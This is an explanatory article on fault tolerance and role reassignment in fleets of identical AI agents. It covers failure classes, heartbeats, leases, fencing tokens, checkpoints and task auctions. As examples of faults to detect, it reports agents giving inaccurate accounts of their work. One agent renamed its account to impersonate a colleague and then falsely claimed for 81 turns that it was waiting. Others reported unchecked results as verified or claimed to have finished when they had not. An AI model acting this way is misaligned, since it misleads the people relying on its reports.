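# Fault tolerance and role reassignment in fleets of identical AI agents

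## What a fleet of identical agents is and how its members fail

A fleet of identical AI agents is a group of copies of one AI system that share a job or draw on a common pool of jobs. Each agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads its instructions and the results so far, chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a code editor or a web browser, and repeats. Ordinary software called the harness starts the agents, gives them tools, stores their work and stops them. Agents in a fleet break down, and fault tolerance is the system's ability to keep working when they do.

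Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, ran a fleet of this kind on software projects. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes hundreds of agents working on a single project at once and producing over a million lines of code. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were divided into planners, workers and judges, and that a custom software layer coordinated them. According to Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. A role, such as planner, worker or judge, is a bundle of instructions, tools, permissions and responsibility that one agent holds for a time. The role remains when that agent stops, so if a planner stops, another agent can take over the planning.

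Agents in a fleet are identical if they run on the same model and software. They may still have different prompts, histories, tools and amounts of money or time remaining. Cursor's fleet would count as identical if its planners and workers differed only in their instructions and resources, but not if the operator gave the planner a stronger model. Identical agents can also produce different output. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a model generates its request afresh on every retry, so the second attempt may differ from the first in content and form. A fresh copy therefore has the same abilities as the agent it replaces, but it lacks that agent's knowledge of where the work stood.

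Wang and colleagues count the harness as part of the agent. Treating the harness and the agent separately is more useful for a fleet, because one harness often serves every member and a defect in it can affect them all at once.

### Fault, error and failure

The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Suppose the harness has a bug that cuts off any file longer than a certain length. The bug is a fault, and it lies dormant until an agent opens a long file. The agent's incomplete picture of that file is then an error. It causes no failure if the agent never needs the missing part, but the agent fails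 if it writes code that contradicts that part and hands the code over.

These labels depend on the level of the system being described. A component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it, so the agent's failure in this example is a fault in the fleet, which may or may not fail as a result. Similarly, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) treats a tool server's failure as an external fault for the agent that calls it. Much confusion in the literature comes from authors who do not specify the level, and Gärtner, in *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments*, repeats an old complaint that one person's failure is another's fault and a third person's error. In what follows, a member's failure counts as a fault of the fleet.

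Fault tolerance, strictly, means that the service continues unchanged, while graceful degradation means that it continues at a lower level. If a job needs 200 working agents and the fleet has ten spares, it can lose ten members and still finish on time, with no change visible to the customer. Without spares, the same loss leaves 190 agents working at 95% of the planned pace. Avižienis and colleagues call this reduced service a partial failure, and they note that a specification may name several reduced modes, such as slow service or emergency service. They also warn that spares that silently cover for losses conceal the shrinking reserve. In this example, the eleventh loss would slow the job unexpectedly unless someone had been tracking the number of spares left.

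Gärtner gives a formal definition of fault tolerance that applies quite well to fleets. Let P be the set of states in which everything is in order, and T a larger set that contains P. A program tolerates a class of faults if three conditions hold: every state in P is also in T; neither the program's own steps nor the faults can take the system out of T; and once the faults stop for long enough, the program's own steps bring the system back into P. For a fleet, P might be "every task is finished, waiting in the pool, or assigned to a working agent". When an agent dies, its task is still assigned to it. That state is outside P but inside T, provided that the task list survives and that the harness returns such tasks to the pool. If the crash also wipes the task list, the system has left T, and the definition no longer guarantees recovery. To apply the definition, a designer has to list the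 faults the fleet is supposed to survive, because "fault-tolerant" has no clear meaning without such a list.

### The classes of fault

Textbooks sort faults by what the rest of the system can observe. St. Olaf College's *Fault tolerance* lists the usual five classes: crash, omission, timing, response and Byzantine. All five occur among language-model agents.

**Crash.** The member works correctly until it halts, and then does nothing more. Who&When, a public collection of failed runs by groups of agents, includes 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs four helpers. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of these runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request, which crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of the 26, the surrounding script then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. People who labelled the collection blamed an agent other than the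 orchestrator in 21 of those 25. Lecture notes from UNSW distinguish fail-stop crashes, which the other parties can detect, from fail-silent ones, which they cannot. The 25 Magentic-One crashes were worse than fail-silent because the script's output looked like a result.

A **missed message** occurs when an agent fails to send or receive something that another agent depends on. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed messages between agents that were planning, doing and checking tasks. In website-administration tasks that had succeeded without interference, they dropped the message that passed on the worker's evidence. No run succeeded when the evidence had only that route, but between 94.4% and 100% did, depending on the model, when a second copy went straight to the deciding agent.

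**Lateness** occurs when the right result arrives after it has stopped being useful. Whether a message counts as late or missed depends on how long the receiver waits. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, for instance, the same kind of fixed network delay showed up as a late message in 58.3% of runs and as a timeout in the other 41.7%.

**Wrong output.** The agent answers on time and in the proper format, but the answer is bad. Ordinary server software reports most of its problems through an error code. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) notes that a language model's false statement arrives with the code for success. For much the same reason, *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of breakdowns in the services that run such models, has a separate axis for loud and silent failures. Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7% of 8,335 failed runs with full records had continued without any immediate sign of trouble.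 The share was 76.2% where the injected fault was a message with part of its content missing. In one run, the checking agent accepted a message that was well formed except for three missing required fields. The difference between kinds of fault is a more reliable finding than the overall 20.7%, which depends on the mix of faults the researchers chose to inject and so does not estimate how often fleets in use fail silently.

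A member showing **Byzantine behaviour** may do or say anything, including different things to different members. For example, an agent might tell the coordinator that its tests passed and tell the reviewer that they are still running. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them lie.

Researchers disagree about how to classify a language model's honest mistakes. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts them as Byzantine faults, grouping an agent that follows the protocol but hallucinates with one that an attacker controls, because the reliable agents cannot tell the two apart. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats them as crash faults, on the grounds that they are incorrect but not hostile. The choice determines whether a group needs 3f + 1 members or only 2f + 1 to withstand f faulty ones. Calling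 these mistakes crashes is inaccurate, though, because a crashed agent casts no vote, while a mistaken one casts a wrong vote that other agents may act on. But Avižienis and colleagues observe that assuming the worst of every member, while it covers more possible failures, requires more copies and more complicated machinery, and that the added complexity can make the whole system less dependable.

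How long a fault lasts does not depend on its class. A provider's rate limit may block an agent's request once and allow it a minute later, while an agent that has spent its budget stays down until somebody increases the budget.

### Cases that fit badly

The failure classes were designed for processors, which have fewer ways than agents to stay busy without making progress. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that was told to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It had not crashed, its message had arrived, and it completed each turn promptly.

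Gärtner distinguishes between safety and liveness properties. A safety property says that some bad thing never happens, and an observer can identify the moment it is violated. A liveness property says that some good thing eventually happens. No finite period of observation can show that it has been violated, because an agent that hasn't replied yet might still do so. In practice the operator has to set a deadline so that an observer can tell when an agent is late, though any deadline will sometimes lead the operator to treat a slow agent as failed.

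An agent that does good work on the wrong task is harder to classify. In 10 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, a managing agent had passed its group a garbled or substituted description of the task, so the group never saw the real question. The workers may have delivered correct service according to their brief, but the output was not what the user wanted. The definition of failure in Avižienis and colleagues covers this case, since it includes services whose specification did not describe the intended function. The fault is the manager's, so replacing a worker does not help, because an identical copy with the same brief will very likely answer the same wrong question. A checker who compares the answer with the brief will also miss the error.

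An agent may also stop early and say it has finished. A crashed agent leaves its task visibly open, whereas this one closes it with a false report. The damage to the fleet comes from this wrong output, whether the agent produced it by mistake or on purpose. Wang and colleagues attached the label "premature termination" to 22 of their 95 runs, though the label does not require that the agent claimed success. In 72 of the 95 runs the system delivered a wrong output, and in 23 it delivered no answer, so a fleet that checks only for missing answers would have missed most of these failures. These counts need some caution because a language model did the annotation without a human check of agreement, and the collections hold only failed runs, mostly on question-answering and programming tasks. The count of orchestrator crashes came from a plain text search, so it does not depend on the model's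 annotation.

### Why failure is routine

A large fleet can have frequent failures even when each agent seems fairly reliable. If each agent fails on average once in 50 hours of running and is promptly replaced, a fleet of N agents averages N/50 failures an hour. For 200 agents, that is four an hour, or one about every 15 minutes. If failures are also independent and the rate is constant over time, the chance of an hour without a failure is e^(−N/50). The 50-hour figure is illustrative, and real rates vary with the model, the task and the provider.

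| Agents in the fleet | Average time between failures | Chance of an hour without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 hours | 98% |
| 10 | 5 hours | 82% |
| 200 | 15 minutes | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 3 minutes | practically none |

Babaoglu (1991), in *Tools and Techniques for Adding Fault Tolerance to Distributed and Parallel Programs*, made the same point about the parallel computers of his day: a long computation on enough parts is likely to meet a failure, however reliable each part is. The length of the task matters as much as the size of the fleet. On these assumptions, about 18% of tasks that take one agent ten hours will lose that agent before they finish. If nobody replaces the lost agents, a fleet of 200 will shrink to about 170 after eight hours and about seven after a week, and Cursor's experiments ran for weeks.

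Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the only failure is a provider outage that takes down all 200 agents together, once every 50 hours on average. Each agent still fails once in 50 hours, and the fleet still averages four agent failures an hour, but the spares go down with the rest. Avižienis and colleagues accept identical copies as protection against hardware that breaks at random and against bugs that appear only under rare, hard-to-repeat conditions. They say the copies need separate designs to protect against a bug that the same input triggers every time. Identical agents run the same model and software, so the 15-minute figure describes their scattered failures but not the ones that stop many agents at once.

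At four failures an hour, restarting agents by hand for weeks is impractical. The fleet first has to detect that a member has failed, from a missed deadline, a missing signal or a check on its output. It then has to recover the work by finding what the lost agent had finished and making the rest available to the other agents. It also has to fill the failed agent's role, because if that agent assigned the tasks, those returned to the pool will stay there until another agent takes over. The software that does all this can fail as well, and Avižienis and colleagues insist that it needs its own protection. In the Magentic-One runs, the orchestrator had an ordinary crash, and the script around the agents turned it into a false answer.

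## Noticing a failed agent and recovering its work

The simplest way to notice a dead agent is to have every agent send a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and to suspect any agent whose message is overdue. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, describe a version in which each process (a running program) periodically sends an "is-alive" message to all the others. If process p receives nothing from process q before a timeout runs out, p adds q to its list of suspects. If a message from q later arrives, p removes q from the list and lengthens its timeout for q, so that a similar delay is less likely to cause the same mistake. In a fleet of AI agents, the harness usually keeps the list, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

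An early example comes from robot swarms, which used light instead of messages. In *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009) programmed robots to flash their lights and adjust their timing to their neighbours' until they flashed together, as some fireflies do. When a robot broke down completely, it stopped flashing, and working robots nearby detected the failure from the missing flash. The method needed no central monitor and worked both on real robots and in simulation. But a flash shows only that the robot's controller is running. A robot with a jammed wheel would keep flashing unless it was programmed to stop when it detected a fault in itself.

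### Why a slow agent can look dead

If messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, no timeout can reliably distinguish a crashed agent from a delayed message. Suppose agent B has waited ten minutes for a message from agent A. A may have crashed, or it may be working normally while its messages are stuck in the network. B has received nothing in either case, so whatever rule it uses, it will reach the same conclusion in both and be wrong in one. Waiting another hour does not help, because the delay could be longer than that.

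*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) assumes that processes run at any speed, messages take any length of time to arrive, and there are no synchronised clocks for setting timeouts. A process therefore cannot tell whether another has stopped or is only slow. The paper proves that, under these conditions, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group reaches a common decision if even one member may stop without notice. It does not rule out solutions in practice, but concludes that designers need more realistic assumptions about timing or weaker demands on the solution.

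Networks usually deliver messages quickly but are occasionally very slow. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) mentions an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds. It also mentions programs that froze for several minutes while they cleared unused memory. Response times vary even more for language-model agents. One call to a model may take two seconds and the next ten minutes, depending on how long the model reasons and how busy the provider is, and a tool call may start a test suite that runs for an hour. A timeout is therefore a guess about whether an agent has failed, and the designer has to decide how often it may be wrong and whether it should err towards giving up on working agents or waiting too long for failed ones.

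In 1996, Chandra and Toueg introduced the terms *completeness* and *accuracy* for these two kinds of error. Completeness concerns crashes that the detector misses. Strong completeness means that every working process eventually suspects every crashed process permanently, while weak completeness requires only that at least one working process does so for each crash. Accuracy concerns false suspicions. Strong accuracy means that no process is suspected before it crashes, and weak accuracy means that at least one working process is never suspected. Since even weak accuracy is hard to achieve, Chandra and Toueg also define "eventual" versions of both forms of accuracy, which need to hold only from some point onwards.

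A failure detector needs both completeness and accuracy, because it could be complete by suspecting every process or accurate by suspecting none. Weak completeness is easy to strengthen. Each process regularly sends its list of suspects to the others. A process that receives a list adds those names to its own list and removes the sender, which is evidently still running. Eventually every working process suspects the crashed one, and the exchange adds no false suspicions that the accuracy properties forbid. Accuracy can't be strengthened in a similar way, because it depends on how the network and the members behave.

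For this reason Chandra and Toueg designed their procedures so that a false suspicion could delay the result but not make it wrong. If the detector keeps making mistakes forever, the processes may never reach a decision, but they still won't reach conflicting ones. A fleet can follow the same principle by ensuring that replacing a working agent by mistake wastes some work without corrupting any.

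### A live process and advancing work

These definitions cover only crashes, but an agent can fail without crashing. If a separate part of the harness sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds, the heartbeats continue while the agent waits for a model call that will never return. Sending a heartbeat only after each completed step would reveal the hung call. It would not reveal the problem with the agent that renamed its own account and then waited 81 turns for a reply, because that agent completed every turn on time. Wang and colleagues count 98 actions in its 22-minute run, but only renaming the account and messaging the wrong person changed anything outside the agent.

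The state of the work is better evidence of progress. On a software job, the harness can record when a failing test last began to pass, or when an agent last closed a subtask that another check confirmed. On a research job, it might count new sourced facts. It can then compare the time and money spent since the last such change with what the task normally needs. The number of steps is a poor measure because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, as Wang and colleagues point out. Their annotators labeled 33 of the 95 failed runs "step repetition", and judged that a rule for stopping stalled agents could have applied to 38 of them.

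Such a rule also produces false alarms. An agent that reads a large code base for half an hour changes nothing, but may be doing exactly what the task requires. The limit therefore has to vary with the kind of task, and when an agent exceeds it, it is better to check on the agent than to replace it immediately.

In *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to catch bad work sooner by checking each agent's reasoning after every step. Their program converts the reasoning into a list of numbers and compares it with reasoning from past failures of the same system. The method relies on failures recurring, and some evidence supports this. In one of the three systems they examined, two kinds of error accounted for about 95% of failures. Each check took about five seconds. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct,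 ranged from 74% to 86%. These results are preliminary, and an F1 score does not show whether a detector mostly misses failures or mostly raises false alarms, which have very different consequences for a fleet. The method would also be weakest on kinds of failure it had no record of.

### Leases and fencing tokens

If the harness suspects that an agent has failed, it could kill the agent by shutting down the machine or container it runs in. According to Chandra and Toueg, Isis, an early toolkit for distributed programs, forced wrongly suspected processes to crash, so that every suspicion became true. But the harness's shutdown command may be delayed, and requests that the agent sent earlier may still be travelling through the network.

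A lease solves part of the problem by giving an agent a claim on a task that expires at a set time unless the agent renews it. An ordinary lock doesn't expire, so it stays locked if its holder dies. Cursor ran into this problem when agents failed while holding locks. In *Leases* (1989), Gray and Cheriton proposed the method for computers that keep local copies of shared files. They found that non-Byzantine failures would then affect the system's speed but not its correctness, and that short leases would keep the slowdown small.

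That result depends on the old holder stopping when its lease expires. An agent that freezes while holding a lease may wake after it has expired and carry on working. Kleppmann explains that checking the clock before each write does not remove the danger, because the program can freeze between the check and the write, or the network can delay the write. HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug.

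A fencing token closes the gap. Each time somebody takes a lease on the task, the lease service issues a number higher than the last, and the holder attaches it to every write. The store that receives the writes keeps the highest number it has seen and rejects anything lower. Suppose that agent A takes a task at noon with a 15-minute lease, and then stalls:

| Time | Event | Highest token in the store |
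|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | A takes the task with token 1, registers the token and stalls | 1 |
| 12:15 | A's lease lapses; B takes the task with token 2 and registers it | 2 |
| 12:20 | A wakes and sends a write with token 1; the store rejects it | 2 |
| 12:30 | B finishes and sends a write with token 2; the store accepts it | 2 |

Neither the harness nor B had to determine whether A was dead. If A had crashed permanently, the first two rows and the last would be unchanged.

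B should register its token with the store before it reads anything. In Kleppmann's version, the store receives the new token only when the new holder first writes. If B had spent its first ten minutes reading, the store would still have had 1 as its highest token at 12:20 and would have accepted A's write, changing the files while B was using them. Hazelcast, a data-storage software company, documents a lock that uses such tokens. A client that misses its heartbeats loses the lock, and the outside service then rejects its late write.

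The scheme needs a store that checks tokens, and most websites and email services that agents use do not check them. The harness can route requests to these services through a gateway that checks the token first, but it cannot recall a request that has already left the gateway.

The service that issues the leases can also fail. Redlock, the method that Kleppmann's article criticises, spreads a lock over five servers and grants it to any client that obtains a majority. Suppose one client holds the lock on three servers and the clock on one of them jumps forward. The grant on that server expires early, a second client obtains the lock there and on the remaining two servers, and both clients have now been granted a majority. Redlock also doesn't issue an increasing token that a store could use to tell the two clients apart. Redlock's author published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann conceded that it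 made some good points but kept his conclusion. A fleet can avoid the problem by keeping its tasks in one reliable database, which can increase the token in the same operation that assigns the task, but the fleet then depends on that database.

A lease without tokens is enough for some tasks. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that protect correctness. If two agents summarise the same web page, the operator only pays twice for one summary, so a lease alone will do. Editing a shared configuration file needs tokens as well, because one agent may silently erase the other's changes.

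### How long to wait

A short lease replaces dead agents quickly but also takes tasks away from slow ones. In the earlier example, a fleet of 200 agents has about four crashes an hour. Suppose each agent completes 60 steps an hour and renews its lease after every step. Suppose also that one step in 200 takes more than three minutes, and none takes more than 15.

With a 15-minute lease, the four crashed agents leave their tasks idle for at most 60 of the fleet's 12,000 agent-minutes an hour. With a three-minute lease, that loss falls to at most 12. But about 60 of the roughly 12,000 steps the fleet completes each hour take longer than three minutes, so about 60 healthy agents lose their tasks. If each needless replacement throws away five minutes of work, the fleet loses another 300 agent-minutes an hour. The longer lease is better here, even though the fleet responds more slowly to each real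 crash.

An agent's lease should be shorter if other agents depend on it. When a coordinator stops for 15 minutes and the workers have no tasks in hand, a fleet of 200 can lose close to 3,000 agent-minutes, so the lease on the coordinator's role should be much shorter than the lease on a worker's task. The harness should also check how many agents stopped responding at the same time. If half the fleet stops within the same minute, the cause is probably the provider or the network, and starting a hundred replacements would only add to the load.

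What triggers a lease renewal matters as much as the lease's length. If the harness renews the lease automatically while the process runs, a stalled agent can keep its task indefinitely. Requiring a completed step for each renewal, or some evidence of progress for long tasks, lets the lease expire when the work stops.

### Checkpoints and how often to save them

A replacement costs less if the new agent can start from a checkpoint, a saved state from which interrupted work can resume. Saving takes time too, and an agent that saves constantly gets little else done. John Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, worked out the balance. If each checkpoint costs C minutes and the agent saves one every T minutes, saving takes up a share C/T of its time. If failures occur every M minutes on average, each one destroys about half an interval of work, which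 costs a further share T/(2M). The total is smallest when

T = √(2CM).

If a checkpoint takes one minute and the agent fails every 8 hours (480 minutes), the best interval between checkpoints is √960, or about 31 minutes. Saving and lost work then each take about 3.2% of the agent's time. Together they would take about 20% if the agent saved every five minutes, and about 25% if it saved every four hours.

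For a fleet, the right value of M depends on how much work one failure destroys. In the fleet of 200, each agent fails about once in 50 hours. If every agent saves its own work and can restart alone, M is 3,000 minutes, the best interval is about 77 minutes, and the fleet loses under 3% of its time. If the agents' work is so interdependent that one failure sends all 200 back to the last common checkpoint, M is the 15 minutes between failures anywhere in the fleet. The best interval drops to about five and a half minutes, and the fleet spends more than a third of its time saving and redoing work. The formula is only a rough guide in this second case, because it assumes that C is much smaller than M. Still, the difference is a strong reason to divide a job into tasks that can fail separately.

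Young's formula also assumes that somebody notices the failure immediately. An agent may save several checkpoints that contain a mistake before anyone notices it, so the harness needs to keep older checkpoints too.

### Actions that are safe to repeat

Restoring an agent's state does not undo what the agent has done to the outside world. Suppose that in the earlier example A had sent a supplier £500 at 12:01 and stalled before recording it. A's lease was valid at the time, so a fencing token would not have stopped the payment. B takes over at 12:15, sees an unpaid invoice and pays it again.

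Changing the order does not solve this, because a crash between the two steps leaves a payment with no record if the agent pays first, or a record with no payment if it records first. Recording the intention first is still better, because B then knows that a payment may have gone out and can ask the bank.

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the invoice's status to paid" is idempotent, but "send £500" is not. A payment service can make sending money safe to repeat with an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to the request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the result of the first payment without paying again.

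Wang and colleagues warn that a key computed from the wording of a language-model agent's request may not match on a retry, because the wording may have changed. For example, A might write "Invoice 4417, March", and B might write "Payment for invoice 4417". The harness should derive the key from something that stays the same when the agent changes, such as the task number and the payment's position in the plan, and store the key before the first attempt.

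Duplicates appear to be common without these precautions. Wang and colleagues cite two benchmarks from 2026. In LIMBO, leading models repeated a write that was still in progress, or that the system had redelivered, in 56–74% of episodes. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. Idempotency keys on every write cut one of LIMBO's duplicate rates from 28% to 4%. These tests were designed to provoke the problem, so they do not show how often it arises in ordinary use.

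When a service does not accept idempotency keys, designers can delay actions or plan how to compensate for them. Cordon, one of the systems Wang and colleagues review, holds external actions in an outbox and releases them only after checking the whole sequence. Other systems store a compensating action for each step, such as a refund for a payment, but a refund can also fail, and sending a correction does not undo the original email.

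### Why replay needs stored answers

A conventional program can often recover by replay: the harness loads the last checkpoint, feeds in the same inputs and reaches the same state as before. Replay is not guaranteed to work for a language model, which usually picks each word partly at random. Even without that randomness, small differences in how the provider's hardware does the calculation can change the output, and the provider may have updated the model since the first run. One different choice early on can lead the second run to use other files and take other actions, so the record of the first run's external effects no longer matches what the second run has done.

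To reproduce a run up to the point of interruption, the harness must store every model response and tool result, and read them back instead of calling the model or tool again. The model generates new output only after the last recorded step. The harness also needs the instructions, the model's version, the state of the files, the remaining budget, and a list of outward actions with their keys and outcomes. Young's interval does not apply to that list. However rarely the agent saves the rest, the list has to be up to date before every outward action, because a single missing entry can lead to a second payment.

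The harness should look up permissions afresh rather than restore them from the checkpoint. Wang and colleagues describe attacks in which rolling an agent back restores an authority it should no longer have. Summaries also need care, because if an agent summarizes "not checked" as "verified" in its notes, the checkpoint will preserve the error. The new agent needs much less saved state if it only has to continue the job rather than reproduce the old run. In an experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler, for example, fresh sessions picked up the work by reading progress files.

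### What recovery could have reached in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs suggests that returning to an earlier state is often not useful, though all of the above assumes that it is. The runs came from six multi-agent systems, and 88 of them belonged to the Who&When collection. A separate instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each complete record and filled in a 38-field form. The fields covered the earliest fault that led to the final failure, whether anything in the record contradicted the error, whether anybody noticed and responded, and which controls could have both detected the error and reached it.

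The errors usually entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. In 71 runs, the first error was in the agents' understanding of the task or the facts, such as a plan or a belief about what a web page showed. The most common fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information (40 runs), followed by an invented fact or result (25). In a three-hour run with the median gap and a checkpoint every 31 minutes, three or four checkpoints would contain the error before the symptom appeared.

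Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the plan, the brief or the stopping rule was at fault, so the restored agent would have followed it again. A harness would also have to identify which checkpoint predated the error, and a checkpoint can't detect errors by itself. This is probably why the annotator listed checkpoints for only one run among the controls that could both detect the error and act on it.

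| Control | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the worker ignored | 70 | 11 |
| Task terms fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for stopping stalled agents | 38 | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |
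| Checkpoint and restore | 1 | 0 |

The judge scores well because evidence of the error was often available. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the symptom appeared, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the places as verified. Problems were flagged in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Magentic-One's orchestrator, for instance, detected loops and changed its next action but kept the assumption that had caused them, and they came back in another form.

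Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of recovery with a small model. At each step, an agent without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and an agent with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of agents survive 100 steps. If an agent with an error has a 25% chance per step of removing it, about 60% survive. The probabilities are invented, but the model shows how much survival can depend on removing the error itself.

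The table is weaker evidence than the counts of what happened, because nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. In 52 of the 88 Who&When runs, the annotator marked the error as starting within one step of the point that human labellers had called decisive. In many of the others, the marked start was more than one step earlier, which is reasonable for a protocol that looks for the first fault. The sample also provides little evidence about repeated payments, since in 92 of the sample's runs no action touched a shared or outside system.

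The content-filter crashes described earlier ended 45% of the hand-crafted Who&When runs and none of the 126 automatically generated ones. Nearly all of these crashes were followed by an answer that no agent had produced. The harness could have detected them without a timeout or any judgement, because the provider returned an explicit error code when the orchestrator tried to update its record of progress. The harness should then have stored the run's state and reported that it had no answer. Starting an identical orchestrator from that state might not have helped, because with the same history and instructions it would probably have sent much the same request to the same filter. The harness would first have had to change what the new orchestrator read.

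## Assigning and reassigning roles while the fleet runs

A fleet that recovers a dead agent's work still has to fill the agent's role. If the agent that reviews every change to a code base stops, the harness can recover the half-finished review from a checkpoint, but the next change will need a reviewer too. A task is one piece of work with an end, such as reviewing change 212, while a role lasts longer and involves many tasks. An agent's capabilities are the things it can do, and they limit the roles it can hold. Identical agents start with the same capabilities, but one may lose a capability during the run, for example when its password for a website expires.

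In *Evaluating Task-General Resilience Mechanisms in a Multi-Robot Team Task*, Staley and Scheutz simulated two robots maintaining a space station. Each robot could hold two roles, repairing fuel tubes and scanning the station for damaged ones. The experimenters broke one robot's repair tool, which the robot could not sense directly. In one condition, the robot carried on as before. In the other, it inferred from several failed repairs that it could no longer make repairs, dropped that role, kept the scanning role and posted the change where its partner could read it. The partner then used the scans to decide where to go. In 17 trials, teams repaired an average of 9.35 tubes with role switching and 7.58 without.

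The simulation stopped at 18 repairs, which two undamaged robots always reached, so the experiment does not show what share of the loss role switching recovered. It also does not separate the benefit of taking on the new role from the benefit of giving up the old one. A broken robot that did not detect its fault kept trying to repair the same tube. Since the robots' rules sent them only to unoccupied wings of the station, it may also have kept its partner away from tubes that needed repair.

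### What moves with a role

Under fixed allocation, somebody decides before the run which agent holds which role, and a failure leaves a gap until a person or a script fills it. Under dynamic allocation, the fleet or its harness decides during the run. Fallback lists are a compromise between the two. *Multi-agent orchestration*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, recommends an ordered list of substitutes for each critical agent, with a note of how much each substitution lowers quality. It also recommends a catalogue of capabilities, so that software can search for a replacement by capability rather than by name. The guide reports no test results, but it warns that teams write fallback lists, never test them, and discover the gaps during real incidents.

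With identical agents, the difficulty is to choose one of the many possible substitutes and give it what it needs.

| What moves | Example for a code reviewer | What happens if it stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The review rules, including those added during the run | The new reviewer applies outdated rules |
| Tools and permissions | The right to approve changes, which the old reviewer loses | Nobody can approve changes, or two agents can |
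| Unfinished state | Open reviews and objections already raised | Other agents have to answer the same objections twice |
| Notice to the others | The new reviewer's address | Changes go to an agent that no longer reads them |

A failed agent cannot write a handoff, so the record of its unfinished work has to exist before the failure. The role also needs a lease, with a fencing token on every approval, so that if the old holder was only slow, any approvals it issues after the role is reassigned can be rejected.

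### Claiming from a shared list

The simplest method is to let the agents choose their own work. The harness keeps a list of open work in a store. An idle agent picks an entry and writes a claim on it, and the store accepts only the first claim. The agent whose claim is accepted does the work, records the result, removes the claim and picks another entry.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes agents that claimed tasks using ordinary programming tools. Each agent had its own copy of the project and claimed a task by adding a small text file, named after the task, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that kept the copies in sync, forced the second to choose another.

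If an agent dies, another can take over its entry once the lease on the claim expires. Carlini mentions no expiry time for his lock files. One of his agents once accidentally killed its own process, along with the loop that would have started its next session. A lock file left behind this way would block its task until another agent or a person removed it.

The list can hold roles as well as tasks. An entry might read "reviewer for the next two hours", and an agent would claim and renew it like any other. The weakness is that no agent is responsible for the whole job. Agents may pass over a vague or difficult entry for days, and if an important task is missing from the list, no agent is responsible for adding it.

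### Assignment by a coordinator

A coordinator assigns and reassigns roles. It keeps a table of roles and their holders, sends each idle agent a brief, collects reports and updates the table. If a worker misses its deadline, the coordinator gives the role and the old holder's notes to another worker. Because one agent makes every choice, two workers do not receive the same role by accident. If the coordinator fails, the workers finish their current work and then wait for a new coordinator.

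A healthy coordinator can still slow the fleet down. If each of 200 agents finishes a task every 20 minutes, the fleet needs 600 assignments an hour. A language-model coordinator that takes ten seconds per assignment can make only 360. Ordinary software can assign routine tasks in milliseconds, leaving the model free for decisions that need judgement. AWS similarly recommends a central arbiter that acts only when agents conflict, and workers that can finish work in progress during a short outage of the coordinating software.

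### Auctions

In an auction, the agent with the work and the agents that could do it both have a say. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed the best-known version for networks of cooperating computers, or nodes. The node that hands out a task is its manager, and the node that carries it out is the contractor. Any node can take either role, and a node often holds both at once for different tasks. The procedure has five steps:

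1. The manager announces the task, with a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline.
2. Each node that meets the conditions ranks the task against others it has heard about.
3. An idle node bids on a task that suits it and lists any information it would need to do the work.
4. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task, sending the missing information with the award. If a bid is good enough, it need not wait for the deadline.
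5. The contractor does the work and reports the result. It may also split the task and auction the parts, which makes it the manager of those.

Smith's main example is a simulated network that tracked vehicle traffic. Managers chose sensors whose positions and types would cover an area well, and sensors chose the nearest manager to avoid communication problems, so assignments reflected both concerns. If an announcement brings no bids, the manager can ask every node to answer immediately with a reason. If the nodes are busy, the manager waits and tries again; if none is eligible, it can loosen the eligibility conditions. When nearly all the nodes are busy, the auction can run in reverse, with idle nodes announcing that they are free.

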